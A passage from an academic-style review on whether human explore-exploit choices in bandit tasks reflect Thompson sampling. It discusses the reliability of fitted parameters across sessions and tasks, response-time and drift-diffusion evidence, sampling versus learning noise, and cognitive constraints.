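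The Horizon Task's scores were the least stable because they are differences between short and long games. People's weights on value correlated across the two sessions at 0.52 in short games alone and 0.57 in long games alone. Subtracting one weight from the other removes most of what is stable about a person and keeps the noise from both. Even at the group level, the horizon changed the weight on value in the first session but not in the second. Hiding the past payouts and halving the number of games may have contributed.

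Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (*Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, 2024) followed 90 people who played the safe/risky task every week for 12 weeks. Among the 66 who missed no sessions, the ICC was 0.49 for the weight on V, 0.61 for RU and 0.62 for the Thompson-like term.

To help the fitting, Schurr and colleagues replaced V with its sign in that last term, V/TU, so the term is 1/TU when arm 1 looks better and −1/TU when arm 2 does. Its size is therefore the same whether an arm looks better by 1 point or by 10, whereas a Thompson sampler is far more likely to choose an arm that looks 10 points better than one that looks 1 point better. The replacement fitted choices better in a separate data set, which is mild evidence against Thompson sampling as a description of how people choose in this task. The figure of 0.62 shows that people differ reliably in how much more consistent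 their choices are when they know both arms well.

Schurr and colleagues argue that low stability can reflect real change in people, not just poor measurement. When they simulated people whose weights never changed, their method estimated almost perfect stability. In the real data, all three weights rose with practice, and those on the two uncertainty terms jumped between the first and second weeks. People also gave less weight to relative uncertainty in weeks when their mood was better. A single-session experiment therefore measures people's weights when they are changing fastest.

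The stability comes partly from the estimation method, though, because it assumes that each person's weekly weights cluster around a personal average, which pulls that person's estimates together. When Schurr and colleagues dropped that assumption, every weight became less stable, and most of the stability values across their seven tasks were poor.

Models that ignore uncertainty also give estimates that are often unstable over time. In one online experiment, 69 people chose between pairs of pictures that won or lost money, and repeated the task five weeks later. The ICCs for their learning rates and choice randomness ranged from 0.02 to 0.52, depending on the model and the fitting method. A second group of 47 people did a task where the better option sometimes changed, and their ICCs ranged from 0.01 to 0.71. The ICCs for personality scores in the same people ranged from 0.67 to 0.93. Simulations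 again suggested that the method could have detected stable learners, at least for some parameters. These results matter for Thompson sampling because V and TU come from a model of learning, so a person who learns differently from one month to the next will seem to explore differently.

Another experiment tested whether fitted parameters predict what a person does later. Fifty people played a restless bandit with gains and losses in two sessions, two weeks apart. Using each person's own parameters from the first session, the model assigned an average probability of 42% to their choices in the second, compared with 25% for random guessing. But the group's average parameters did about as well (p = 0.30 for the difference).

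### The same people in different tasks

Agreement across tasks was weak too. Witte and colleagues found that the weights on value had very low correlations between tasks, including a negative one (−0.17) between the restless and two-armed bandits. The weights on uncertainty correlated at 0.39 between those two tasks, but at only 0.12 and 0.17 between the Horizon Task and the others.

Noise accounts for some of this. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, give the standard formula for how it shrinks a correlation:

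observed correlation = true correlation × √(ICC₁ × ICC₂)

With an ICC of 0.51 in each task, two weights that measured the same thing would correlate at only about 0.51. The observed correlation of 0.39 is about three quarters of that, so the two-armed and restless bandits may well measure a shared response to uncertainty. Noise can't explain the negative correlation between the weights on value. The overlap between V and V/TU probably does, since someone who cared a lot about value in the two-armed task could end up with a low weight on V and a high one on V/TU. Consistent with this, people with higher weights on V/TU in that task tended to have higher weights on value in the restless bandit.

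The two tasks may share something other than exploration, however. In the restless bandit, the average weight on uncertainty was negative in both sessions (−0.41 and −0.47, against 0.15 and 0.18 for value). Taken literally, these weights mean that one extra point of standard deviation put people off as much as losing about 2.7 points of reward. Avoiding uncertain arms lowered their earnings, because in simulations a bonus for uncertain arms clearly raised earnings in this task.

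The model had no term for perseveration, which can look like uncertainty avoidance in a restless bandit. People's rates of switching arms correlated at 0.36 to 0.49 across the three tasks, more strongly than most of the weights did. A steady tendency to stick or switch could therefore explain some of the agreement between the uncertainty weights. In the two-armed task, the weight on RU was positive overall but turned negative after about five choices, when people had usually settled on an arm.

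In *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024) looked for a general tendency to explore in a wider range of tasks. They preregistered the study and tested 678 people with four self-report measures and five tasks, including a bandit, a search for good combinations of features, and a task in which people open boxes until they decide to stop. They scored behaviour directly, for example by how often a person switched arms, without fitting a choice model.

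Only two correlations between different tasks were reliably above zero, at 0.17 and 0.23. For most of the others, the data were good enough to conclude that the true correlation was below 0.2. One of these was between two tasks with almost the same structure, in which people sample options for free before committing to one. No statistical model that assumed a general tendency to explore described the scores well. People were fairly consistent within each task, however. When 254 of them repeated the study a month later, their scores on each task correlated at 0.44 to 0.69 with their earlier ones.

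Anvari and colleagues did not measure uncertainty-scaled randomness, so their result is not direct evidence about Thompson sampling. A person could sample from her beliefs in every task and still switch often in one and rarely in another, because her uncertainty would differ between tasks. But the result undermines the practice of calling someone "an explorer" after one bandit task.

### What improved without the Thompson term

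Witte and colleagues then removed V/TU from the two-armed model, used only the long games of the Horizon Task, and ran a factor analysis, which estimates what the scores from several tasks have in common and sets aside what is specific to each.

Removing V/TU reduced the confusion between weights in the recovery check to an acceptable level, and the weights on value agreed better across tasks. All three tasks contributed to a common value factor, whose scores correlated at 0.78 between sessions. But the individual weights in the two-armed task became slightly less stable (0.41 for V and 0.50 for RU).

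The uncertainty factor was less well supported. It depended mostly on the restless bandit, with a loading of 0.89 (the correlation between the task's weight and the factor), compared with 0.44 for the two-armed task and 0.14 for the Horizon Task. If habit affects the restless bandit's weight, it affects this factor too. A model with both factors worked only on the second session's data, where it fitted much better than a model with a single exploration factor, although the two factors correlated at 0.64. So a person's response to value seems to be distinct from their response to uncertainty. These results don't show whether Thompson-like randomness is distinct from either, because Witte and colleagues had to remove it to get a usable measure.

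The Horizon Task may have contributed so little because people had almost no reason to explore in it. In Witte and colleagues' games, choosing the less familiar arm once more never changed which arm had the higher average payout. In Zajkowski and colleagues' games, it did so 12.5% of the time, usually for the better. In the first free choice of long games, people showed little or no preference for the less familiar arm. They disliked that arm in short games, and this dislike faded when more choices remained, which explains most of what had looked like extra curiosity in long games.

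The value factor correlated at 0.37 with working memory, and the uncertainty factor at 0.16. We should expect a link with memory if the weights partly measure learning. A person who forgets payouts would get a low weight on V, or on V/TU if that term is in the model, even if she followed her own estimates perfectly.

Neither factor correlated significantly with questionnaire scores for exploration, openness, mood, or anxiety and depression. The correlation between the uncertainty factor and a curiosity questionnaire, for example, was 0.15. People may explore differently in life than in a slot machine game. Witte and colleagues also note that the best strategy in such games usually earns only a few cents more than a simple shortcut, so people may not bother to use it.

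### Group averages and individual scores

None of this makes the group results false, because an average can be precise even when each person's score is not. Suppose people's true weights on V/TU average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the measurement error for each person has the same standard deviation. The ICC would be only 0.5, but the average across 236 people would be accurate to within about 0.04. If everybody had the same true weight, the ICC would be zero and the average would be even more precise.

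*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) drew wide attention to the fact that a task can show a robust effect across a group yet measure differences between individuals unreliably. *Reliability and statistical power* illustrates this with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. People take longer to name blue ink when the word is "red" than when it is "blue", and even a small study will show this, but a person's delay in one session poorly predicts their delay in the next.

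So the findings from experiments that compare conditions within the same people are still good evidence. These include the steeper slope between safe arms, the shift towards risky or fluctuating arms, and the extra variability in long games of the Horizon Task. But the reply applies only to random error. A model that leaves out habit may distort everyone's weights in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove that distortion.

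Comparisons between groups of people don't have this protection. Karvelis and Diaconescu show that when scores are unreliable, the observed difference between two groups, in standard deviations, is the true difference multiplied by the square root of the ICC. With the ICC of 0.48 for V/TU, a true difference of half a standard deviation would appear as about 0.35. A researcher would then need about 260 people in two equal groups, instead of about 125, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

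Gershman and Tzovaras's gene study and Dubois and colleagues' drug study had far fewer than 260 people, so their findings about individual weights, positive or negative, are weak evidence. The correlation between V/TU weights and earnings in Tomov and colleagues' 31 participants is equally uncertain. Tomov and colleagues also point to evidence that directed and random exploration develop differently with age to support separating the two, but this evidence again depends on comparing groups.

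Fan and colleagues' results on somatic anxiety are better supported, because the lower weight on RU appeared in two groups of about 500 people. Their failure to find a link between anxiety and V/TU is much less informative, because V and V/TU overlap so much in tasks of this kind. Working memory might also explain part of the anxiety findings, since people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression had lower working memory scores in Witte and colleagues' data (r = −0.24).

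Other research on anxiety is divided. *Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety* covers six studies, three of which linked anxiety to more exploration and three to less. The first three all used bandit tasks with several arms, and the others used foraging, Horizon or volatile bandit tasks. However, the review treats Fan and colleagues' two-armed bandit as a Horizon Task, so the split by task is less clear than it appears. *Directed exploration is elevated in affective disorders* reports more directed exploration in people with affective disorders, but less directed exploration when the researchers induced bodily anxiety.

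Researchers still compare people using a single task. *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* relates brain structure to parameters from the extended version of Thompson sampling that fit best in Maggie's Farm. Such a correlation can be read as a fact about how a person samples only if the sampling parameter also predicts that person's choices in a different task.

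## Whether a mind could carry out Thompson sampling

Even if a person's weight on V/TU were stable and the same in every task, it would not be clear what the weight measured. "People use Thompson sampling" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

- People's choices match the formula. Choice data can test this, if the experiment varies V and TU enough to tell the formula from its rivals.
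- People hold a range of plausible values for each option and draw from it. Testing this takes evidence about the process, such as response times, reported estimates, or links between one choice and the next.
- People explore this way because it is efficient. This requires showing that the rule earns enough to justify the effort, and that people adjust when exploring becomes costlier or less useful.

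Most experiments so far test whether people's choices match the Thompson sampling formula. A person could match it without drawing any samples, and would not match it if they drew samples from badly mistaken beliefs.

### Drawing samples or adding noise

For a Thompson sampler, drawing from a Gaussian posterior is the same as adding noise to the estimate, so she chooses arm 1 when

Q(1) + σ(1)ε₁ > Q(2) + σ(2)ε₂

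where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent draws from a standard Gaussian. Now take a person who never imagines possible values. She compares her two estimates, but the comparison gets less reliable the less she knows, and she chooses arm 1 when

V + TU × ε > 0

Both people choose arm 1 with probability Φ(V/TU), and so does someone who calculates that probability and then chooses at random according to it. If their beliefs are Gaussian, we can't distinguish these three people by their choices between two arms, however many choices we observe. A positive weight on V/TU therefore supports all three processes equally, however precisely we estimate it.

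People's choices could show whether they sample from their beliefs or add random noise to their estimates when those beliefs are lopsided. In the earlier example, one arm won on all three of its tries and another is known to pay 82% of the time. A sampler chooses the first arm 55% of the time. Someone who estimates that the first arm pays 80% of the time, and adds symmetrical noise with the same spread as the sampler's beliefs, chooses it only 45% of the time.

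Asking people for their estimates straight after a choice might also help distinguish sampling from noise in the comparison. Suppose a learner has tried two noisy arms once each, and arm 1 looks 2 points better. On the trials where a sampler picks arm 2, her draw for arm 2 is on average 3.5 points above her draw for arm 1. If she reports those draws, she will rate arm 2 higher, whereas someone whose noise enters only at the comparison will still rate arm 1 higher. The test is imperfect because a sampler might draw again before answering, and people may adjust their answers to justify their choices. Fan and colleagues asked for guesses only at the end of each game, so their data can't show which process people used.

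Studies of noise in other tasks support the same conclusion. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Noise in Cognition* that different kinds of noise have nearly the same effect on choices between two options, and they recommend studying people's estimates instead.

### What the rule demands

To use Thompson sampling, a person must keep an estimate and a measure of uncertainty for every arm and update both after each payout. On every trial, they must also make a new draw for each arm, independent of all earlier draws. This takes four numbers in memory and two draws per choice with two arms, and sixteen numbers and eight draws with eight arms.

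Outside simple bandits, the hard part of Thompson sampling is calculating the uncertainty. Abir and colleagues note that there is only preliminary evidence about which approximations people use to do this. Even in Fan and colleagues' two-armed task, people's reported confidence only loosely tracked an ideal learner's uncertainty.

One group of theories removes much of this difficulty. On these accounts, people don't store a standard deviation at all. They can judge how well a candidate value fits what they have seen, and they generate samples by moving from one candidate to another. Sanborn and colleagues describe the standard method, Markov chain Monte Carlo. Applied to one arm, it has three steps:

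1. Start with a possible value for the arm's average.
2. Think of a nearby value and compare how plausible the two are.
3. Move to the new value if it is more plausible. If it is less plausible, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two plausibilities.

After the noisy arm pays 10 points on its first try, an ideal learner has an estimate of 8.6 with a variance of 13.8. If a person's current value is 9 and the next candidate is 13, the candidate is about half as plausible, so she moves to it about half the time. Over many steps, she visits values as often as they would occur in draws from the posterior, without needing to know its mean or spread.

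Sampling theories also explain why people might use very few samples. In *One and Done?* (2014), Vul and colleagues argued that if sampling takes time, making many quick decisions from one or a few samples can earn more in the long run than making fewer, more careful ones. Suppose someone must pick the better of two options, and the probability she gives to the first being better is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. She picks correctly 75% of the time if she uses her full beliefs, 70% if she goes with the majority of three samples, and 67% if she uses a single sample. If each sample takes as long as everything else involved in the choice, one sample gives her nearly twice as many correct choices per minute as three.

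With two arms, drawing one sample of each arm's value from one's beliefs and choosing the arm with the higher sample is exactly Thompson sampling. In Vul and colleagues' argument, people accept the resulting randomness to save time, but in a bandit it also gives them information about the arms. Evidence that people decide from single samples would therefore support the claim that they draw samples, but would not show that they do so in order to explore.

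These theories also don't easily explain why people's weights are so small. Drawing one value per arm gives a weight of 1 on V/TU, and drawing several gives a higher weight, but Witte and colleagues' estimate corresponds to only about 0.35. If their participants drew one value per arm from the ideal learner's beliefs, those draws would account for only about 12% of the variance in their choices, and the rest would have to come from another source that also grew with uncertainty. Alternatively, people may be much less certain than the ideal learner, in which case they could be sampling from their own beliefs.

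### Samples that depend on each other

Thompson's rule assumes that each draw is independent of the last. The method above doesn't produce independent draws, because each value is close to the one before. Sanborn and colleagues argue that human judgments aren't independent either.

In one of the experiments they review, people tried to tap a key every three seconds, up to 1,000 times, with no feedback. The intervals drifted up and down over long stretches, whereas independent Gaussian errors would have scattered them evenly around each person's average. Most changes from one interval to the next were small, but very large ones were more common than a Gaussian distribution allows, and large changes tended to follow large changes. People who predicted prices showed the same excess of large changes. A version of the sampling method that runs several chains at once, and so occasionally jumps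 to a distant value, reproduced much of this pattern. In a price prediction task, this version fitted the great majority of participants better than models without sampling.

In another experiment, participants were asked to name heights at random. Their answers followed the real distribution of heights, but consecutive answers were too close together to be independent random draws and often kept rising or falling for several turns. This is good evidence that people can generate values from their beliefs, but it doesn't show that they do so unprompted when they choose between slot machines.

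If people's draws are correlated from one trial to the next, their choices should come in streaks. When two arms look equally good and the learner's beliefs are no longer changing much, independent draws lead her to repeat her last choice half the time. If the difference between her draws on one trial correlates at 0.5 with the difference on the next, she repeats it 67% of the time, and at 0.9 she repeats it 86% of the time. Over a long run, she still chooses each arm half the time, as Φ(V/TU) predicts. A researcher who included a habit term would attribute the streaks to perseveration, and one who left it out might mistake them for a dislike of uncertainty.

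The direction of the effect isn't certain, though. When people try to produce random sequences, including sequences with only two possible items, they repeat items too rarely. A bandit player who thinks of exploration as varying their choices might do the same. None of the choice models in the previous sections allows one trial's draw to influence the next, so their fits don't show whether people's draws are independent.

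### Response times

Response times provide evidence that choices lack. A drift-diffusion model treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total moves towards the better-looking arm at a rate that depends on the signal, while noise pushes it up and down, and the person responds when it reaches one of two thresholds. If μ is the signal, c² the variance of the noise and β the distance to each threshold, the total reaches the threshold for the better-looking arm with probability

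1 / (1 + exp(−2βμ/c²))

Halving the signal, halving the threshold, and doubling the noise variance all have the same effect on choices. But a weaker signal slows decisions, and a lower threshold speeds them up.

Samuel Feng and colleagues used this difference in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism*. They fitted the model to the first free choices of 46 people in two existing sets of Horizon Task data. People took about 0.7 seconds to make this choice, compared with 0.4 seconds for most of the forced ones, and they were slowest when the two arms had paid about the same. In long games, reward had less influence on how quickly they responded. They were also slower overall in long games, which suggests a weaker signal, except when the arms looked equal and one was less familiar.

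In the fitted model, most of the extra randomness in long games came from a lower signal-to-noise ratio, which fell to about 65% of its value in short games. The threshold fell only to 93%. Together these changes would make choices about 1.7 times as noisy, but the increase was about 2.2 to 2.3 times in the standard choice model fitted to the same people. Part of the increase is therefore unexplained, perhaps because the simple link between the two models holds only approximately. Feng and colleagues add that behaviour can't show whether the signal weakened or the noise grew, and that finding out would require measuring both in the brain.

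The cause may also differ between groups. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, a later analysis of the same task, attributes older adults' reduced random exploration to the threshold. Two people could therefore make equally variable choices through different processes.

Thompson's rule makes no prediction about response times until someone specifies when sampling stops. Suppose a person repeatedly draws a value for each arm and adds up the differences, which have mean V and standard deviation TU. She might stop after one draw, when one arm is ahead by a fixed number of points, or when it is ahead by an amount that grows with her uncertainty. The table gives the approximate number of draws she needs when one arm looks 2 points better, using the same noisy arms as before and treating the draws as a continuous stream.

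| When she stops | Each arm tried ten times | Each arm tried once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After one draw | 1 | 1 |
| When one arm leads by 10 points | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| When one arm leads by 2 × TU | 1.7 | 3.4 |

Her choices become more consistent as she learns under all three stopping rules, so choices alone would look roughly like Thompson sampling, but her response times would differ. With a fixed lead, she decides faster when she knows less, because wide draws reach that lead sooner. In a study of four-armed bandits with and without a time limit, people responded more slowly and built up evidence more slowly when uncertainty was greater. That fits the third stopping rule better than the other two, but it would also fit people who never sample and find unfamiliar options harder to think about.

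Accumulating samples doesn't explain the weaker signal in long games of the Horizon Task, because V/TU doesn't depend on how many choices are left. Feng and colleagues suggest that the evidence people accumulate might come from mental simulations of possible futures, as in Wilson and colleagues' theory of deep exploration. In that case, the length of the game could affect the evidence.

### Imprecise learning

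In all of these accounts, the randomness enters when a person chooses, but it could instead enter earlier, while she is learning. Sanborn and colleagues call this computational noise, and they describe an experiment that measured it outside bandit tasks. People combined several uncertain cues to decide which of several answers was right, and they saw exactly the same trials more than once. Errors in combining the cues explained almost all of the gap between people and an ideal observer, and about two thirds of this noise varied between repeats of the same trial.

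Similar errors in a bandit task can look like exploration. Suppose a learner updates her estimates as the Kalman filter does, but each update includes a random error with a standard deviation half the size of the update. She always takes the arm with the higher estimate, so she never explores deliberately. The table shows how far her estimate of a noisy arm typically is from the filter's, alongside the filter's uncertainty.

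| Tries of the arm | Typical error in her estimate | Posterior standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Her errors are large at first because the first payouts change her estimates the most. They shrink as later updates get smaller and the effect of early mistakes fades. A researcher who calculates V and TU from the filter would see her choices become more consistent as uncertainty falls, at nearly the rate that Thompson sampling predicts. Her choices would show a clear positive weight on V/TU, although she has no sense of how uncertain she is.

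A noisy learner keeps her mistaken estimate of an arm until its next payout, whereas a sampler draws again on every trial and so may change her mind without learning anything new. Suppose each arm has been tried once, one looks 2 points better, and the experimenter hides the payouts for the next two choices. The sampler chooses different arms about 46% of the time, while the noisy learner always chooses the same arm twice. We can't tell the two apart from Wang and Wilson's repeated games, because participants saw the payouts again the second time and could make new mistakes.

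In a bandit task with drifting rewards, the model that described people best had noise in each update that grew with the size of the update. The researchers concluded that most choices that went against people's best estimates came from this noise rather than exploration. This is a serious problem for studies that treat every choice of a worse-looking arm as exploratory, including Daw and colleagues' restless-bandit study.

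But learning noise doesn't explain all the variability in people's choices. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* reports that, of three experimental conditions, people chose most variably but learned most precisely in the one with the most unexpected change. If imprecise learning caused all the variability, more precise learning should have made their choices less variable. The researchers also simulated learners with and without each source of variability to measure how much each reduced reward in each condition, and concluded that people adjust both to suit their circumstances.

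Findling and Wyart (2024), in *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, found that moderate noise in the internal calculations of artificial neural networks helped them cope with kinds of uncertainty they had not been trained on. Noisy choices may therefore help a learner even if the noise isn't part of a strategy for exploring. So the benefits of randomness are weaker evidence that people choose randomly to get them.

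### Exploring with limited memory and attention

Testing whether people explore efficiently requires measuring the effort of exploring as well as the reward. Brown, Hallquist and colleagues (2022), in *Humans adaptively resolve the explore-exploit dilemma under cognitive constraints*, varied the mental effort that a bandit task required. Their 95 students chose between four or eight segments of a circle, each of which paid a nickel with a fixed probability between 35% and 65%. Past outcomes either stayed on the screen or did not. Each block began with forced choices, followed by 30 free ones. As in the Horizon Task, the researchers analysed the first free choice.

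With four segments and the outcomes on the screen, people's uncertainty bonus had a weight of 2.48. Hiding the outcomes lowered the weight by 2.80, and doubling the number of segments lowered it by 3.92. Either change alone made the bonus slightly negative. Brown and colleagues interpret this as an adjustment people make in advance to protect their ability to choose known good options. With either change, people were somewhat more likely to choose segments that had always paid, whereas being overwhelmed would have moved their choices closer to chance.

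The bonus was small even in the easiest condition. By Brown and colleagues' formula, it was about 0.07 units larger for a segment the person had never tried than for one that had paid on its only try. The estimated reward was 1.3 units higher for the segment that had paid.

This experiment didn't test Thompson sampling, because its choice rule had a single setting for randomness in each condition. It does give some evidence against a simple version of Thompson sampling, in which someone who remembers less about the segments she has tried should be less certain about them, so her draws should vary more and she should choose the proven segments less often. When Brown and colleagues hid the outcomes, people's choices seemed to follow the estimated values a little less closely, but people more often picked the segments that had always paid. Both effects fell short of the researchers' threshold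 for a clear result.

People were not maximising their winnings either. In simulations with four or eight segments, the learners that avoided uncertain segments most strongly earned the most, and participants explored more than those learners did. With only two segments, some exploration increased earnings, as long as choices were not too random. Brown and colleagues describe people's adjustment as similar to a resource-rational strategy, one that makes the best use of limited mental capacity, but leave calculating that strategy to later work.

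In *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Binz and Schulz (2022) trained artificial learners to earn reward in bandit tasks while limiting the amount of information needed to specify how each learner worked. The resulting models described human exploration better than softmax, UCB or Thompson sampling. People who seem to mix these rules could therefore be following one simple procedure that suits their limits. But the better fit doesn't show that people's minds face the same limit as the models.

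Thompson sampling can be adapted to account for limited capacity. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning With Limited Cognitive Load*, a theoretical paper, the learner samples from her beliefs about the environment but aims for a target that balances how much it earns against how complex it is to pursue, rather than for the best action. She stops exploring once learning more wouldn't help her find this target. If two arms paid 50 and 49.5 points on average, plain Thompson sampling would keep switching between them for a very long time, whereas a learner with limited capacity might settle for either. This version could explain why people stop exploring early, but it adds a new quantity, the target, that researchers would have to measure separately.

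The effort of thinking can also reduce exploration. In the experiment with time limits, people under time pressure sought out uncertain options less, responded less to value and repeated their choices more. Any account based on efficiency must predict all three changes from the effort of thinking. Plain Thompson sampling predicts none of them, unless time pressure also changes what people believe.

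### What very small networks find

Another approach is to let a program find the rule. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted recurrent networks with one to four units to the choices of individual people and animals in six reward-learning tasks. A network with two units can carry at most two numbers from one trial to the next. These networks often predicted choices better than standard learning models, and about as well as much larger networks.

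Small networks are easier to interpret than large ones like those Luo and colleagues used to look for hidden regularities, because researchers can plot how each payout changes the one or two numbers that a small network stores. The plots showed patterns that standard formulas leave out. For example, both the size of an update and the tendency to repeat a choice could depend on how strongly the learner already preferred an option.

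A formula with a fixed habit term and a standard learning rule treats these patterns as noise. If these patterns are stronger when preferences are weak, which is usually early in a game, some of that noise will fall as people learn, and a model with a V/TU term may attribute the drop to that term. The hybrid model has not been tested against this possibility in the safe/risky task. Fitting a small network to choices in that task would show whether total uncertainty still matters once habits and learning rates can vary.

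These networks can't show whether people sample, though. They turn their stored numbers into choice probabilities, as softmax does, and use randomness only when they generate a choice. A person who drew values and a person who added noise would produce the same fitted network.

### The formula as a description of the task

Many researchers would reply that their claims don't depend on how a mind could carry out Thompson sampling. David Marr, a vision scientist, distinguished between what a system computes, the steps by which it computes it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. Two calculators with different circuits can give the same answers, and someone who knows only arithmetic can predict both. Similarly, Φ(V/TU) could describe how people's choices depend on their beliefs even if nobody draws a random value before choosing.

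Qu and colleagues showed that Thompson sampling for two arms is equivalent to minimising an expected loss plus a penalty on each trial. A person who solved that problem and then chose at random in the resulting proportions would behave exactly like a sampler. Predictions about their choices are the same whichever rule we call the "real" one. A formula that gives the correct slope may be enough to predict how often people will try a new product, or to design an experiment in which people explore more.

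Under this defence, the formula only describes choices, so its weights only describe choices too. A researcher can't then treat w₃ as the inverse spread of a person's draws, or look for those draws in the brain, as Tomov and colleagues did when they tested whether motor cortex activity varied more under uncertainty. Linking a drug, a gene or a brain region to "sampling" assumes that people draw samples, which this defence leaves open.

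The defence also doesn't apply to evidence about choices. A description of what people compute has to include everything their choices depend on, and in the Horizon Task their choices depend on how many choices remain. Φ(V/TU) omits the number of remaining choices, however the mind computes the formula.
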